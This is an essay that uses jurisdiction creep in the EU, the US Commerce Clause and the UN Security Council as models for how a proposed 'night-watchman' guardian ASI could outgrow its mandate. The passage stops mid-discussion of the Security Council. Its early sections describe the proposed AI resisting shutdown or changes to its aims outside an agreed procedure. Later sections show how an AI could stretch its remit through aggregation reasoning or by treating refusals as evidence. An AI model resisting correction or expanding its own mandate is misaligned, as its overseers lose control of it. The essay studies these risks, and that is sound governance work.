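# Jurisdiction creep in enforcement institutions as a model for mission creep in a guardian AI

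## What is a guardian AI, and what would count as its mandate creeping?

A guardian AI is a proposed artificial intelligence system, more capable than any rival, with authority only to enforce a short list of rules. The idea comes from a debate about what people should do with artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities, once they know how to make it do what they intend. The guardian would enforce a pluralist framework, a minimal set of common rules under which communities with different values otherwise govern themselves. It would stop wars and engineered plagues, but leave taxes, schools and religion to each community.

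The plan only works if the short list stays short, and human institutions give some reason to doubt that it would. Legislatures, courts and agencies that started with a limited job have often ended up with a much larger one, sometimes without anyone deciding on the change. This is usually called mission creep, jurisdiction creep or mandate creep. Other institutions have kept to narrow work for decades, so it would help to know how the two groups differ before anyone writes a mandate for a guardian AI.

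### The night watchman

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), described a guardian of this kind in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Neyman would give an ASI the same job at the level of countries. He imagines a world where the United States and China are racing towards ASI, war looks possible, and researchers have more or less solved alignment. The night watchman could then be the centrepiece of a treaty to end the race.

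The night watchman would have three central duties: to stop countries from invading one another, to stop large-scale bioterrorism, and to stop anything that would take away its ability to do the first two, above all the building of a comparably powerful ASI not aligned to it. National police would still handle one-off murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would deal with rival ASIs by either blocking their training runs or auditing the resulting systems. It would also keep improving itself, so that other AIs could safely be allowed to do more and more. All this requires some surveillance, which Neyman wants to be minimally intrusive.

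Nobody can foresee every case, so the proposal includes a way to settle doubtful ones. The founding powers would write explicit compromises for the disputes they can predict. For the rest, a panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help would rule on what the text requires, much as courts interpret statutes. Neyman also suggests a possible shortcut in which the ASI would work out the limits of its own mandate. It would be instructed either to simulate a given panel and follow the agreement that panel would reach, or to do whatever a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power, would produce.

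It should be hard to change the system's duties or retire it, and Neyman suggests requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. The text shouldn't name those powers, because the United States and China may not matter much in a century. The night watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or alter its aims outside the agreed procedure.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sketched a forerunner of the guardian AI. This mildly superhuman system, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of many robots, would hold dangerous technology in check and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Governments could also do the central job without an AI enforcer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), has drafted a treaty that leaves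 enforcement to them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories may not build ASI, and states may answer a violation with sanctions and, if other methods fail, with narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved.

### A list that grew on the page

Neyman summarizes the night watchman as an ASI "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace", but the full list of duties is longer. The night watchman should also police premature claims to space. If Singapore traded resources on Earth for the rights to a large part of the reachable universe, and then launched probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop the probes. It should prevent other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that fix values or governments more or less permanently, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power. It should also prevent underhanded negotiation, such as the United States threatening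 Muslim countries with a batch of drawings of Muhammad unless they sign a deal.

Several readers thought the proposal was no longer a night watchman. One wrote that the post "smuggles in" ideas that would make it fail. This commenter argued that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense, since it uses leverage to change what the other side does, and that few major nations would give that up. The same commenter thought the duty over space was unnecessary because later powers ignore old paper claims, as the rest of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly found lands between them. Another commenter had independently arrived at a similar scheme called "Guardian AI", whose only task was to prevent other powerful self-improving AIs. That commenter would also have it prevent bioweapons, as a second kind of self-replicating weapon, but thought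 general peacekeeping made everything much more difficult.

The extra duties follow from Neyman's two aims, which are preventing catastrophe and not forfeiting the value of the long-term future. The phrase "maintain world peace" covers only the first aim, while space claims and lock-in belong to the second. A government that had agreed to the short description could therefore fairly complain on seeing the full list. Goertzel's sketch has the same mismatch. The AI Nanny's purpose is to keep things under control while humanity thinks, yet its goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods.

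Bargaining can also narrow a mandate. Neyman thinks China might insist on an explicit exception for an invasion of Taiwan, and he would accept that exception with regret.

None of this is creep in the strict sense, because nobody had yet adopted a mandate, but a mandate can also grow while people are still drafting it. An enforcer whose instructions include the words "premature" and "underhanded" starts with more doubtful cases than one that only stops invasions. Even invasion has doubtful cases, and one commenter asked what the night watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests.

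### Principals, mandates and conferral

Economists and political scientists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, which hands over a task, and an agent, which carries it out. In the night watchman's case, the principals are the powers that sign the founding agreement, and the agent is the ASI. Its mandate consists of the tasks and powers they give it and the limits on both. Its jurisdiction is the range of matters, people and places over which it may lawfully act. A night watchman might have jurisdiction over bioweapons in every laboratory on Earth but not over a theft in one of them.

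In law, the principle of conferral means that a body has only the powers its founders gave it. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, in *Title I Common Provisions*, the Union may act only within the competences (powers to act in a given field) that the member states have conferred on it, and the states keep the rest. A guardian AI with "authority to enforce a short list of rules and nothing else" is also a body governed by conferral.

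The rule does not strictly limit the Union to powers written in the treaties. EUR-Lex's *Implied powers*, an entry on the EU's official legal site, explains that the Union also has powers that follow from its express powers or its objectives. Some such doctrine is hard to avoid, because nobody would spell out in a mandate that an inspector may open doors. But an objective such as peace or health could justify almost anything as a means, so much depends on who decides which means the objective implies.

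### Four ways a mandate can change

Suppose one rule in the guardian's text is to prevent the large-scale release of a dangerous pathogen. The guardian's work under that rule could grow in four ways.

Formal amendment is the simplest. The major powers meet, agree that the guardian should also contain natural epidemics, and rewrite the rule.

Reinterpretation changes what people take a mandate's words to cover without changing the words. "Release" first means a deliberate attack, then a laboratory accident, then a style of farming that breeds new strains of influenza. The World Health Organization (WHO) once tried something similar and failed. In 1993 its assembly of member states asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, "in view of the health and environmental effects". In its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* the Court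 declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO may deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health, and that international organisations can have implied powers. But it reasoned that legality was outside a health body's job, because treating the injured is the same work whether or not the bomb was lawful. Judge Weeramantry dissented, holding that the question was entirely within the WHO's sphere, and jurists have disagreed since. The commentary *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* points out that the refusal had little consequence for the Court, because the UN General Assembly had sent it a similar question.

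Expansion by practice happens without any new reading of the mandate. Suppose the guardian inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, then the firms that supply them, then, to save time, the parcels sent between them. No government objects, and ten years later everyone regards parcel inspection as part of the job. Buga (2018), in *Modification of Treaties by Subsequent Practice*, describes the same process in treaty law. The parties' later conduct at first only sheds light on what a treaty means, but it can drift so far from the text that it amounts to changing the treaty.

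The last way is for others to use the body for their own ends. For example, a government might report a clinic run by its opponents as a suspected weapons laboratory, and the guardian would search it because it has a duty to check. The guardian would have claimed no new power and might not know that it was serving a political purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a more direct version, in which companies direct AI enforcers to suit their business interests, or authoritarian governments use them against dissent. In the comments on Neyman's post, one reader proposed AI inspectors whose memory their operators wipe after each search, so that only findings about weapons get out. Another replied that a promise to search only for bioweapons deserves no trust by default, because once the precedent exists people will want to use it for other things.

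From here on, mandate creep means growth in what a body does or claims the power to do, without a formal decision to enlarge its mandate by those entitled to make one. A formal amendment is therefore not creep, however large the new mandate. Expansion by practice is the clearest case of creep. Reinterpretation is creep only when it brings in matters that the old words did not cover. A rule on dangerous pathogens, for example, already covers a virus that nobody had engineered when the powers wrote the rule. People will disagree about where to draw the line, but the farming example is probably creep. Use by others counts as creep when the body ends up doing work that its mandate excludes. It needs separate treatment because it can happen even when the agent is perfectly restrained. Some check on the people who bring the agent its cases might prevent it.

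### When the principals approve afterwards

Mandate creep is hard to judge when a body outgrows its job and its principals then accept the result. The judgment can depend on whom one counts as the principal, as it does in the case of Somalia. American troops went there in 1992 to protect aid deliveries, with what President George H. W. Bush called a "limited objective", and within months they were hunting the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid. *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on Military.com, treats this as a textbook example, but also notes that the hunt took place under a broadened UN mandate. The mission had crept if the principals were the Americans who had heard Bush's promise, but not if the principal was the UN, which had decided to broaden the mandate.

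In 1998 the military analyst Adam Siegel sorted such cases into four types, which The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* summarises. Task accretion means taking on tasks that the original objective requires, and mission shift means taking on tasks that enlarge the mission. Mission transition is an unstated move to new objectives, and mission leap is an explicit choice to change the mission. A lawyer would call a mission leap an amendment, and task accretion looks much like the use of implied powers. Most disputes over the word "creep" concern mission shift and mission transition.

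Calling a change "creep" is also an accusation. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep, the related term for data systems that outgrow their original purpose, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a system's proper activity. By this definition, people who call a change creep are claiming that small steps have added up to a change in kind, and demanding the debate that nobody held. An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that this makes creep sound exceptional, when repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work. The two views are compatible, because a change can be routine and still be overdue for debate.

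In law, later approval often makes an expanded mandate valid, but only if the right parties approve, and it can be surprisingly unclear who they are. At a 1968 conference on the law of treaties, according to the United Nations record, one speaker asked whether the practice of some parties would count if the others stayed silent, or even if they objected. The speaker also asked about states that joined later. The WHO case gives a partial answer, because a vote of the members' own assembly was not enough to widen the mandate. The problem would be worse for a guardian AI, because the text of its mandate would deliberately leave open which countries are the "major powers".

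The order of events is a workable test for creep. A mandate has crept if it grew before a formal decision to expand it, even if later approval made the growth lawful. If the decision came first, the growth was an amendment. The order matters because once the mandate has grown, the principals must choose between accepting the growth and undoing it, which may be a very different choice from the one they would have had at the start.

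### The question, and what history can say about it

The question here is whether a guardian AI that sincerely tries to carry out the mandate its principals wrote would still come to do, or claim the power to do, more than that mandate covers, without a formal decision to enlarge it. This sets aside the danger of systems with the wrong goals, the subject of much writing about powerful AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, also assumes that the system "at least attempts to fulfill its mandate", to see which problems remain.

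The assumption that a guardian AI will follow its mandate is generous. One of Neyman's commenters wondered whether aligning an ASI might be as hopeless as stopping teenagers from drinking. But without that assumption there is little to ask about mandate creep, since a system that ignores its mandate will ignore the limits on it too.

This assumption rules out one familiar explanation of creep, that power corrupts. When Goertzel addressed the worry that an AI Nanny would turn itself into a dictator, he replied that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. He had more trouble with the objection that designers might specify the goals imprecisely and the system might come to read them in a way nobody intended. He proposed giving the Nanny a further goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread the others, but conceded that it could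 misread that one as well. So even if power does not corrupt an AI, its mandate can still creep because it has to act on goals whose wording leaves room for interpretation.

Past institutions are limited evidence on the question. They can show that a mandate has grown in the hands of people acting in good faith, which is enough to refute the claim that good faith suffices to prevent growth. They can also show which wordings and procedures preceded growth, and which bodies stayed narrow under pressure. But the cases are too few to yield a probability, and the best-known ones are well known because the body grew. The causes are also hard to separate cleanly, since the same officials who faced vague wording and urgent crises also had careers and budgets to think about.

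The larger gap is between human enforcers and an ASI as agents. A commenter on Neyman's post suggested that an ASI might offer commitments that others can trust, an impartial judge, and an enforcer that won't use its surveillance for other purposes, all of which human enforcers have lacked. The commenter doubted the first two, because human technology already allows very strong commitments and powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges even when they could find them. If that is right, much of what went wrong in human institutions was due to the principals, and a better agent would still have the same principals.

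## How did Congress's power over interstate commerce grow, and where did the courts stop it?

The US Congress has had a written list of powers since 1789. The Constitution leaves everything else to the states or the people, and adding to the list takes an amendment, which normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. One item, the Commerce Clause, lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States ...". That wording has never changed, yet more than 700 provisions of federal law refer explicitly to interstate or foreign commerce, on subjects including endangered species, child support and sport, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Power to Regulate Commerce* (2014).

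Congress is the agent here, and the principals are the states and people who ratified the Constitution. The Supreme Court rules on doubtful cases, much as Neyman's panel would for the night watchman. The Court has had many such cases because "commerce" is an open-textured term, one whose meaning does not settle how it applies to new cases.

### From steamboats to steel mills

The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the Commerce Clause in full in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). New York had granted a monopoly on steamboats in its waters, and Thomas Gibbons was carrying passengers there from New Jersey under an act of Congress. Lawyers for the monopoly argued that commerce meant only buying and selling, so Congress could not regulate boats. Chief Justice John Marshall replied that commerce is "something more: it is intercourse", and that commerce among the states does not stop at a state's border.

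Marshall reasoned that a list of powers implies that some things are not on it, and that the "completely internal commerce" of a state was therefore left to the state. But he limited internal matters to those that "do not affect other States" and that Congress has no need to touch in carrying out its general powers. Almost everything that later courts allowed Congress to regulate fails one of those two conditions. Marshall also expected elections, rather than judges, to keep Congress from abusing the power.

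Congress made little use of its power over interstate commerce until 1887, when it began to regulate the railways. Over the next few decades the Court let it ban lottery tickets and adulterated food from crossing state lines, but objected when Congress tried to control how factories made the goods. The test case was *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). Congress had barred the products of child labour from interstate commerce, and a father sued on behalf of his two sons, both under sixteen, who worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four, as the ABA Journal's *June 3, 1918* recounts. Justice William Day held that production is not commerce. If it were, he wrote, "all manufacture intended for interstate shipment would be brought under federal control" (quoted in the Encyclopedia.com entry *Hammer v. Dagenhart 247 U.S. 251 (1918)*). Justice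 Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, could not see why Congress might stop the trade in drink but not in goods that children had made.

The Court held to this approach in the early New Deal. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), it unanimously struck down federal wage and hour rules for a Brooklyn slaughterhouse because wages and hours there affected interstate commerce only indirectly. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the majority said the size of an effect had "no bearing" on whether it was direct, so even a strike that cut off the nation's coal supply would have been a local matter beyond Congress's power.

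This limit did stop Congress, but it was hard to apply consistently. Justice Robert Jackson later complained that judges had sometimes used the word "direct" to state a result rather than to reach one. The limit also blocked laws that most of the country wanted. After *Hammer*, Congress tried to use its taxing power against child labour, with a ten per cent tax on the profits of firms that employed children. The Court struck down the tax in 1922, ruling that it was really a penalty. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment giving it power over child labour, but by 1937 only 28 states had ratified it, eight short of the number required.

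The Court changed course that year in *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*, when it voted five to four to uphold a federal law protecting trade unions, on the ground that strikes in the steel industry would obstruct interstate commerce. President Franklin Roosevelt had just threatened to add up to six friendly justices, and historians still argue about how much the threat mattered. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), a unanimous Court upheld federal minimum wages for workers making goods for interstate sale and overruled *Hammer*. Congress now had the power over child labour that the states had not agreed to give it. This was mandate creep by the test of order set out earlier, because Congress's power grew while a formal request to enlarge its mandate was still pending.

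Some of the growth came from economic change rather than creep. The economy became national between 1824 and 1941, so a rule about trade between states came to cover far more of life, even on a fixed reading. That explains the steel case fairly well, since the company's mines, ships and mills spanned several states, but it does not explain the growth that followed.

### 239 bushels of wheat

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm in Ohio, and grew some wheat. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, the federal government used quotas to limit the supply of wheat and keep its price up. Growers who took part received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents. Eighty-one per cent of the growers who voted had approved the quotas.

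According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the government allotted Filburn 11.1 acres for one year's wheat crop, but he sowed 23. The 11.9 extra acres produced 239 bushels, and at a penalty of 49 cents a bushel he owed $117.11. Filburn usually sold part of his wheat, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and kept the rest as seed. Once he threshed the excess wheat, the penalty applied however he used it, so the Court had to decide whether Congress could control wheat that never left the farm.

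The justices unanimously decided that it could. Jackson's argument for the Court runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress may regulate the interstate market in wheat, including the price.
2. A farmer who eats his own wheat does not buy any. If the price rises he may also decide to sell it. Either way, home-grown wheat holds the price down.
3. One farm's effect on the price is trivial, but the effect of all such farms together is not. Consumption on farms varied by more than 20 per cent of average production.
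4. Congress may therefore regulate every such farm, including one whose own effect is trivial.

The third step is the aggregation argument. If each of *n* farms has an effect *e* on the market, the Court asks whether *n* × *e* is substantial, rather than *e* alone. The particular activity before the Court then hardly matters. Somebody has to decide which people count as similar, and if that class is large enough, almost any trivial effect adds up to a substantial one. The second step can be stretched just as far, because most things people do for themselves replace something they might have bought. A family that cooks at home spends less in restaurants, and a parent who looks after a toddler doesn't pay a nursery.

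So the argument has no built-in limit. A judge who wants one has to add a separate rule that certain activities don't count, however large their combined effect. *Wickard* itself was less extreme than this suggests. Both sides had agreed on a detailed account of the wheat trade, so nobody had to guess at the combined effect, and the law exempted farms with no more than fifteen acres of wheat. But Congress chose to include that exemption, and nothing in Jackson's reasoning required it.

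This pattern transfers easily to a guardian AI with a duty to prevent large-scale bioterrorism. No single school laboratory matters to that aim, but together they train the people and buy the equipment that a weapons programme would need. An honest AI could therefore conclude that its mandate covers biology teaching.

### Necessary and proper

The Constitution's list of Congress's powers ends with the power "to make all laws which shall be necessary and proper" for carrying out the others. This is the American version of the implied powers discussed earlier. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Marshall used it to uphold a national bank, though the list doesn't mention one. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a recent government brief (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), summarises his test: a law is necessary if it is "convenient" or "useful" for using a listed power and "plainly adapted"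 to that end.

This clause lets one regulation justify the next. Filburn's wheat was a problem only because Congress had decided to hold the price at nearly three times the world level. Jackson himself wrote that leaving home-grown wheat alone would defeat the Act's purpose of stimulating trade at higher prices. As Congress regulates more, more local activities can interfere with its regulations, and it can claim a need to control those too.

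In 2005, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that Congress's authority over activities that are not themselves interstate commerce "derives from the Necessary and Proper Clause", and that this had been the real basis of the wheat case and others like it. On this reading, a law must be proper as well as necessary, though the requirement that it be proper had little effect for most of the twentieth century.

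### Segregated hotels and restaurants

Congress relied on the same reasoning when it banned racial segregation in hotels and restaurants in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It had tried in 1875 under its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, but the Court struck that law down in 1883 because the amendment restrains states, not private businesses. The Commerce Clause has no such limit, so the government relied on it in 1964.

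Two businesses challenged the new law, and the Court ruled against both unanimously. *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* was a fairly easy case because about three-quarters of the motel's guests came from out of state. *Katzenbach v. McClung* concerned Ollie's Barbecue in Birmingham, Alabama, which served mostly local people and refused to seat Black customers. Its link to interstate commerce was about $70,000 worth of meat from outside the state, 46 per cent of the food it bought in a year. One restaurant's purchases made no difference to the national market, but the Court cited *Wickard* and added up the effects of all restaurants that discriminated. It also accepted evidence that segregation discouraged Black Americans from travelling.

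Many people who think the wheat case absurd would not give these rulings up. Some would rather base them on the Fourteenth Amendment, as Justice William Douglas did in a separate opinion, and it is a bit odd to ban segregation because it affects meat sales. But the Court had rejected that basis in 1883, and a new amendment would have had to get past southern states that practised segregation. If the justices had kept to the 1918 reading, Congress could not have used the commerce power against child labour or segregation at Ollie's Barbecue, and anyone who wants a mandate that cannot creep has to accept losses of this kind.

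### What the Court would not allow

For almost sixty years after 1937, the Court struck down no federal law purely for exceeding the commerce power. In 1992, a student carried a handgun into a Texas high school, and federal prosecutors charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the government defended the law by pointing to the combined economic effects of gun possession in schools. It argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that they disrupt education, which makes the workforce less productive.

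Five of the nine justices rejected this. They confirmed that Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the things and people that move through them, and activities that substantially affect it. But having a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and the Court would not "pile inference upon inference" to connect it to one. Congress had also made no findings about its effect on commerce, and the law did not require any link between a particular gun and interstate trade.

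In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the same five justices struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. This time Congress had gathered extensive findings, and the majority did not dispute that such violence has economic costs. But it held that findings could not settle the question, because if Congress could regulate a crime by tracing all its effects on the economy, it could regulate any crime.

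Aggregation needs an outside limit, and *Lopez* and *Morrison* supplied one by allowing courts to add up the effects of economic activities only. Five years after *Morrison*, *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) showed how much this limit depended on the meaning of "economic". Two Californian patients were using home-grown marijuana on medical advice, as state law allowed. The marijuana was not for sale and had not crossed a state line. The Court still ruled, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid its use.

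The Court returned to aggregation in *Raich* partly because *Lopez* had left room for it. The justices had said in *Lopez* that Congress may regulate trivial local acts when doing so is an essential part of a larger economic scheme, and the Controlled Substances Act regulates the entire national market in drugs. The majority in *Raich* also took a definition of economics from a 1966 dictionary, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities", which covers growing marijuana at home. It required only that Congress have a rational basis for thinking that home-grown marijuana affected the national market, not proof that it did. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress could now regulate "virtually anything". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that the ruling gave Congress an incentive to write broader laws, since a narrow law about guns near schools had failed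 while a sweeping drug law survived because of its breadth.

In 1919 the country had amended its Constitution to ban alcohol. By 2005 nobody thought that a federal ban on marijuana needed an amendment.

### When one power fails, try another

The next limit came in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a charge to the tax authorities. Chief Justice John Roberts and the four justices who dissented from the final result held that Congress may regulate people who are already active in a market, but may not order them into one. They held this even though uninsured people, taken together, shift large medical costs onto everyone else, which should have been enough under *Wickard*. Roberts added that the Necessary and Proper Clause did not authorize the requirement either, because forcing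 people into commerce was not a proper means, even if it was necessary to make the other insurance reforms work.

The distinction between activity and inactivity is weak because a lawyer can often describe the same conduct either way. The government said that the uninsured were active in the market for health care, because almost everyone needs a doctor eventually. The distinction is still a stronger barrier to aggregation than the "economic activity" requirement, because it applies however large the combined effect is.

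Roberts still joined the other four justices to uphold the mandate, by five votes to four, as a tax on going without insurance. People without insurance owed the same charge as before. The mandate now rested on the taxing power because of the limit on the commerce power, just as the ban on segregation had rested on the Commerce Clause because of the limit on the Fourteenth Amendment.

Diversion does restrict what Congress can do. The Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional* quotes a passage from *NFIB* that limits the taxing power to making someone "pay money into the Federal Treasury, no more". Congress could charge people for not buying insurance but could not send them to prison for it. A tax is also easier to abolish than a whole system of regulation, and Congress cut this one to zero from 2019. Diversion does not always work either, as the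 failed tax on child labour showed. Still, if a guardian AI has several duties, a limit written into one duty does little good when another duty supports the same action.

### How much the limits changed

Two of the three provisions that courts found to exceed the commerce power survived in another form. Congress repaired the gun law by requiring that the gun had at some point moved in interstate commerce, which nearly every gun has, and the Congressional Research Service expected courts to uphold the new version. The Supreme Court upheld the insurance mandate as a tax. Only the right to sue in *Morrison* disappeared for good. The same overview called the overall effect of the limits "relatively modest". That may slightly understate it, because this rough count misses any laws that Congress never passed for fear of losing in court, and nobody knows how many there were.

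Lower courts still treat *Raich* as binding. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a challenge by Massachusetts cannabis businesses to the federal marijuana ban. The businesses had argued that federal policy and public attitudes had changed since 2005. According to a 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the result was unsurprising, though *NFIB* may have ruled out some uses of *Raich*. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case (JURIST, *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws*, 2025).

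An 1868 federal law makes it a crime to distil spirits at home, with up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Hobbyists challenged the ban in Texas, and in 2024 a district court struck it down, holding that neither the taxing power, the Necessary and Proper Clause nor the Commerce Clause authorized it, according to *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. On appeal, the government stopped defending the ban as a regulation of commerce and argued only that it was a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax on spirits.

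Two appeals courts then disagreed within eleven days. On 10 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, unanimously ruled the ban unconstitutional. It reasoned that people who are forbidden to make spirits pay no tax on them, so the ban reduces revenue. It also worried that if Congress may outlaw an activity at home because it could conceal something taxable, it may outlaw remote work. On 21 April the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, upheld the ban by two votes to one in the case of John Ream, a brewpub owner who wanted to make whisky for himself and his wife. The majority thought the ban moved drinkers from spirits that might escape the tax to commercial ones that probably would not. It called alcohol a special case and denied that its reasoning would extend Congress's power improperly.

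The historical evidence on hiding stills at home to evade the liquor tax is mixed. Sauer and colleagues, for the government, cite an 1867 congressional report that at least seven-eighths of all spirits were escaping the tax, and testimony about a still in the cellar of a house. Alt, Grossman and Shapiro (2026), for Ream, reply in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the same report was mostly about large commercial distillers who bribed officials, and that two inspectors said they had never found a still hidden in a home. The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about whether the government's theory has a limit. "Might conceal something taxable" can be stretched as far as "affects commerce". The government answers that only alcohol has such a long record of evasion, but this relies on history for a limit that the theory lacks.

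Alt and colleagues also asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*. *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that the government urged the justices to leave the commerce question alone. On 19 October they took the Texas case, as the government had preferred. The Buckeye Institute, which represents Ream, had earlier pointed to a possible motive. Its *Wall Street Journal Distills What's at Stake* quotes the newspaper's "informed speculation" that the Justice Department did not want to give the courts an opening to reconsider the Commerce Clause. The ban did begin as a tax measure, so the tax argument is not a pretext. But a government that has several powers to choose from can avoid a court ruling on the most valuable one by relying on another.

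The U.S. Supreme Court has not yet ruled, and its docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026) lists the hobbyists' brief as due on 13 January 2027. The government's petition raises only the taxing power and the Necessary and Proper Clause. If the hobbyists win on that question alone, *Raich* will remain good law, and Congress could try to pass the same ban again as a regulation of the market in spirits.

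## How did the UN Security Council widen the meaning of a threat to the peace?

The UN Security Council is probably the nearest thing to a night watchman that countries have set up. Its founders gave it one main job, keeping the peace between states, and the legal power to give orders to all of them. In 1945 they were thinking mostly of armies crossing borders. The Council has since applied the phrase "threat to the peace" to a colonial rebellion, a famine, a coup and an epidemic, and it has told every country what to put in its criminal law.

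### The finding that unlocks the other powers

Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Before the Council can use its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may use force under Article 42.

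An Article 39 finding also removes states' main protection against the UN. Article 2(7) bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council can therefore take enforcement measures over a country's internal affairs once it decides that they threaten the peace.

The Charter's drafters deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined so that the Council could judge each case. They also rejected an Egyptian proposal to make enforcement conform to justice and international law, partly because they feared it would weaken the Council. Al-Jbori (2026) argues in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* that leaving the term open now causes trouble because any of five states can veto a finding, so their interests shape what counts as a threat.

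The Council's five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects ten more for two-year terms. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is considering enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

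Practice has also changed the voting rule. The UN Charter's phrase "concurring votes" literally means that all five permanent members must vote in favour, but the Council lets a resolution pass when one of them abstains. The legal scholar Hinojosa Martínez notes in a 2008 article that the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted it. Some of the resolutions that widened the Council's work would have failed if an abstention had blocked them.

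### Rhodesia, South Africa and Libya

In November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. The Council at first determined only that the situation's "continuance in time" was a threat to the peace, in *Resolution 217* (1965). Thirteen months later, in *Resolution 232* (1966), it found that the situation was already a threat, and ordered all members to stop importing Rhodesian tobacco, chrome and other goods and to stop taking part in supplying the territory with oil. France and the Soviet Union abstained. The Council was now treating a rebellion inside one territory as a threat to international peace, and it did not call the case exceptional.

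*Resolution 418* (1977), on South Africa, widened the meaning of a threat to the peace less than it may seem. The Council condemned apartheid and the killing of schoolchildren, but the threat it found was the country's acquisition of arms. It also cited South African attacks on neighbouring states and the fear that the country would soon produce nuclear weapons. A diplomat in 1945 would have recognised most of that as a danger to peace. The Council broke new ground by treating a government's acquisition of arms as the threat, in light of its policies at home and abroad. It voted unanimously and, again, did not claim that the case was special.

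After the Cold War the permanent members agreed more often, and the Council acted faster. American and British authorities had accused two Libyans of blowing up Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The Council asked Libya to cooperate, but Libya did not hand over the men. In *Resolution 748* (1992) the Council determined that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by "concrete actions", and in particular its failure to respond fully to the earlier requests, was a threat to the peace. The Council did not describe this case as exceptional either. The resolution banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to the country. Ten members voted in favour, one more than necessary, and five abstained, including China.

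The Council now treated Libya's disobedience as part of the threat to the peace. A body that can make a request and then treat refusal as a threat can create its own grounds for acting. A guardian AI could do the same by asking to inspect a laboratory and treating a refusal as evidence of a weapons programme. This would be hard to forbid because the AI would sometimes be right, just as Libya's refusal was some evidence of its attitude to terrorism.

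### Two "unique" cases in seven months

By late 1992 civil war had brought famine to Somalia, and armed groups were looting relief supplies. In *Resolution 794* (1992) the Council determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to international peace and security. The finding did not mention refugees or danger to neighbouring countries. The Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" to make aid delivery safe, but stressed the "unique character" of the situation and called for an "exceptional response".

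The next case was Haiti, where the army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. Haiti's representative at the UN asked for a worldwide trade embargo. In *Resolution 841* (1993) the Council banned sales of oil and arms to Haiti. It treated the failure to restore an elected government, with the flow of refugees that might follow, as a threat to peace in the region. It made this finding "in these unique and exceptional circumstances".

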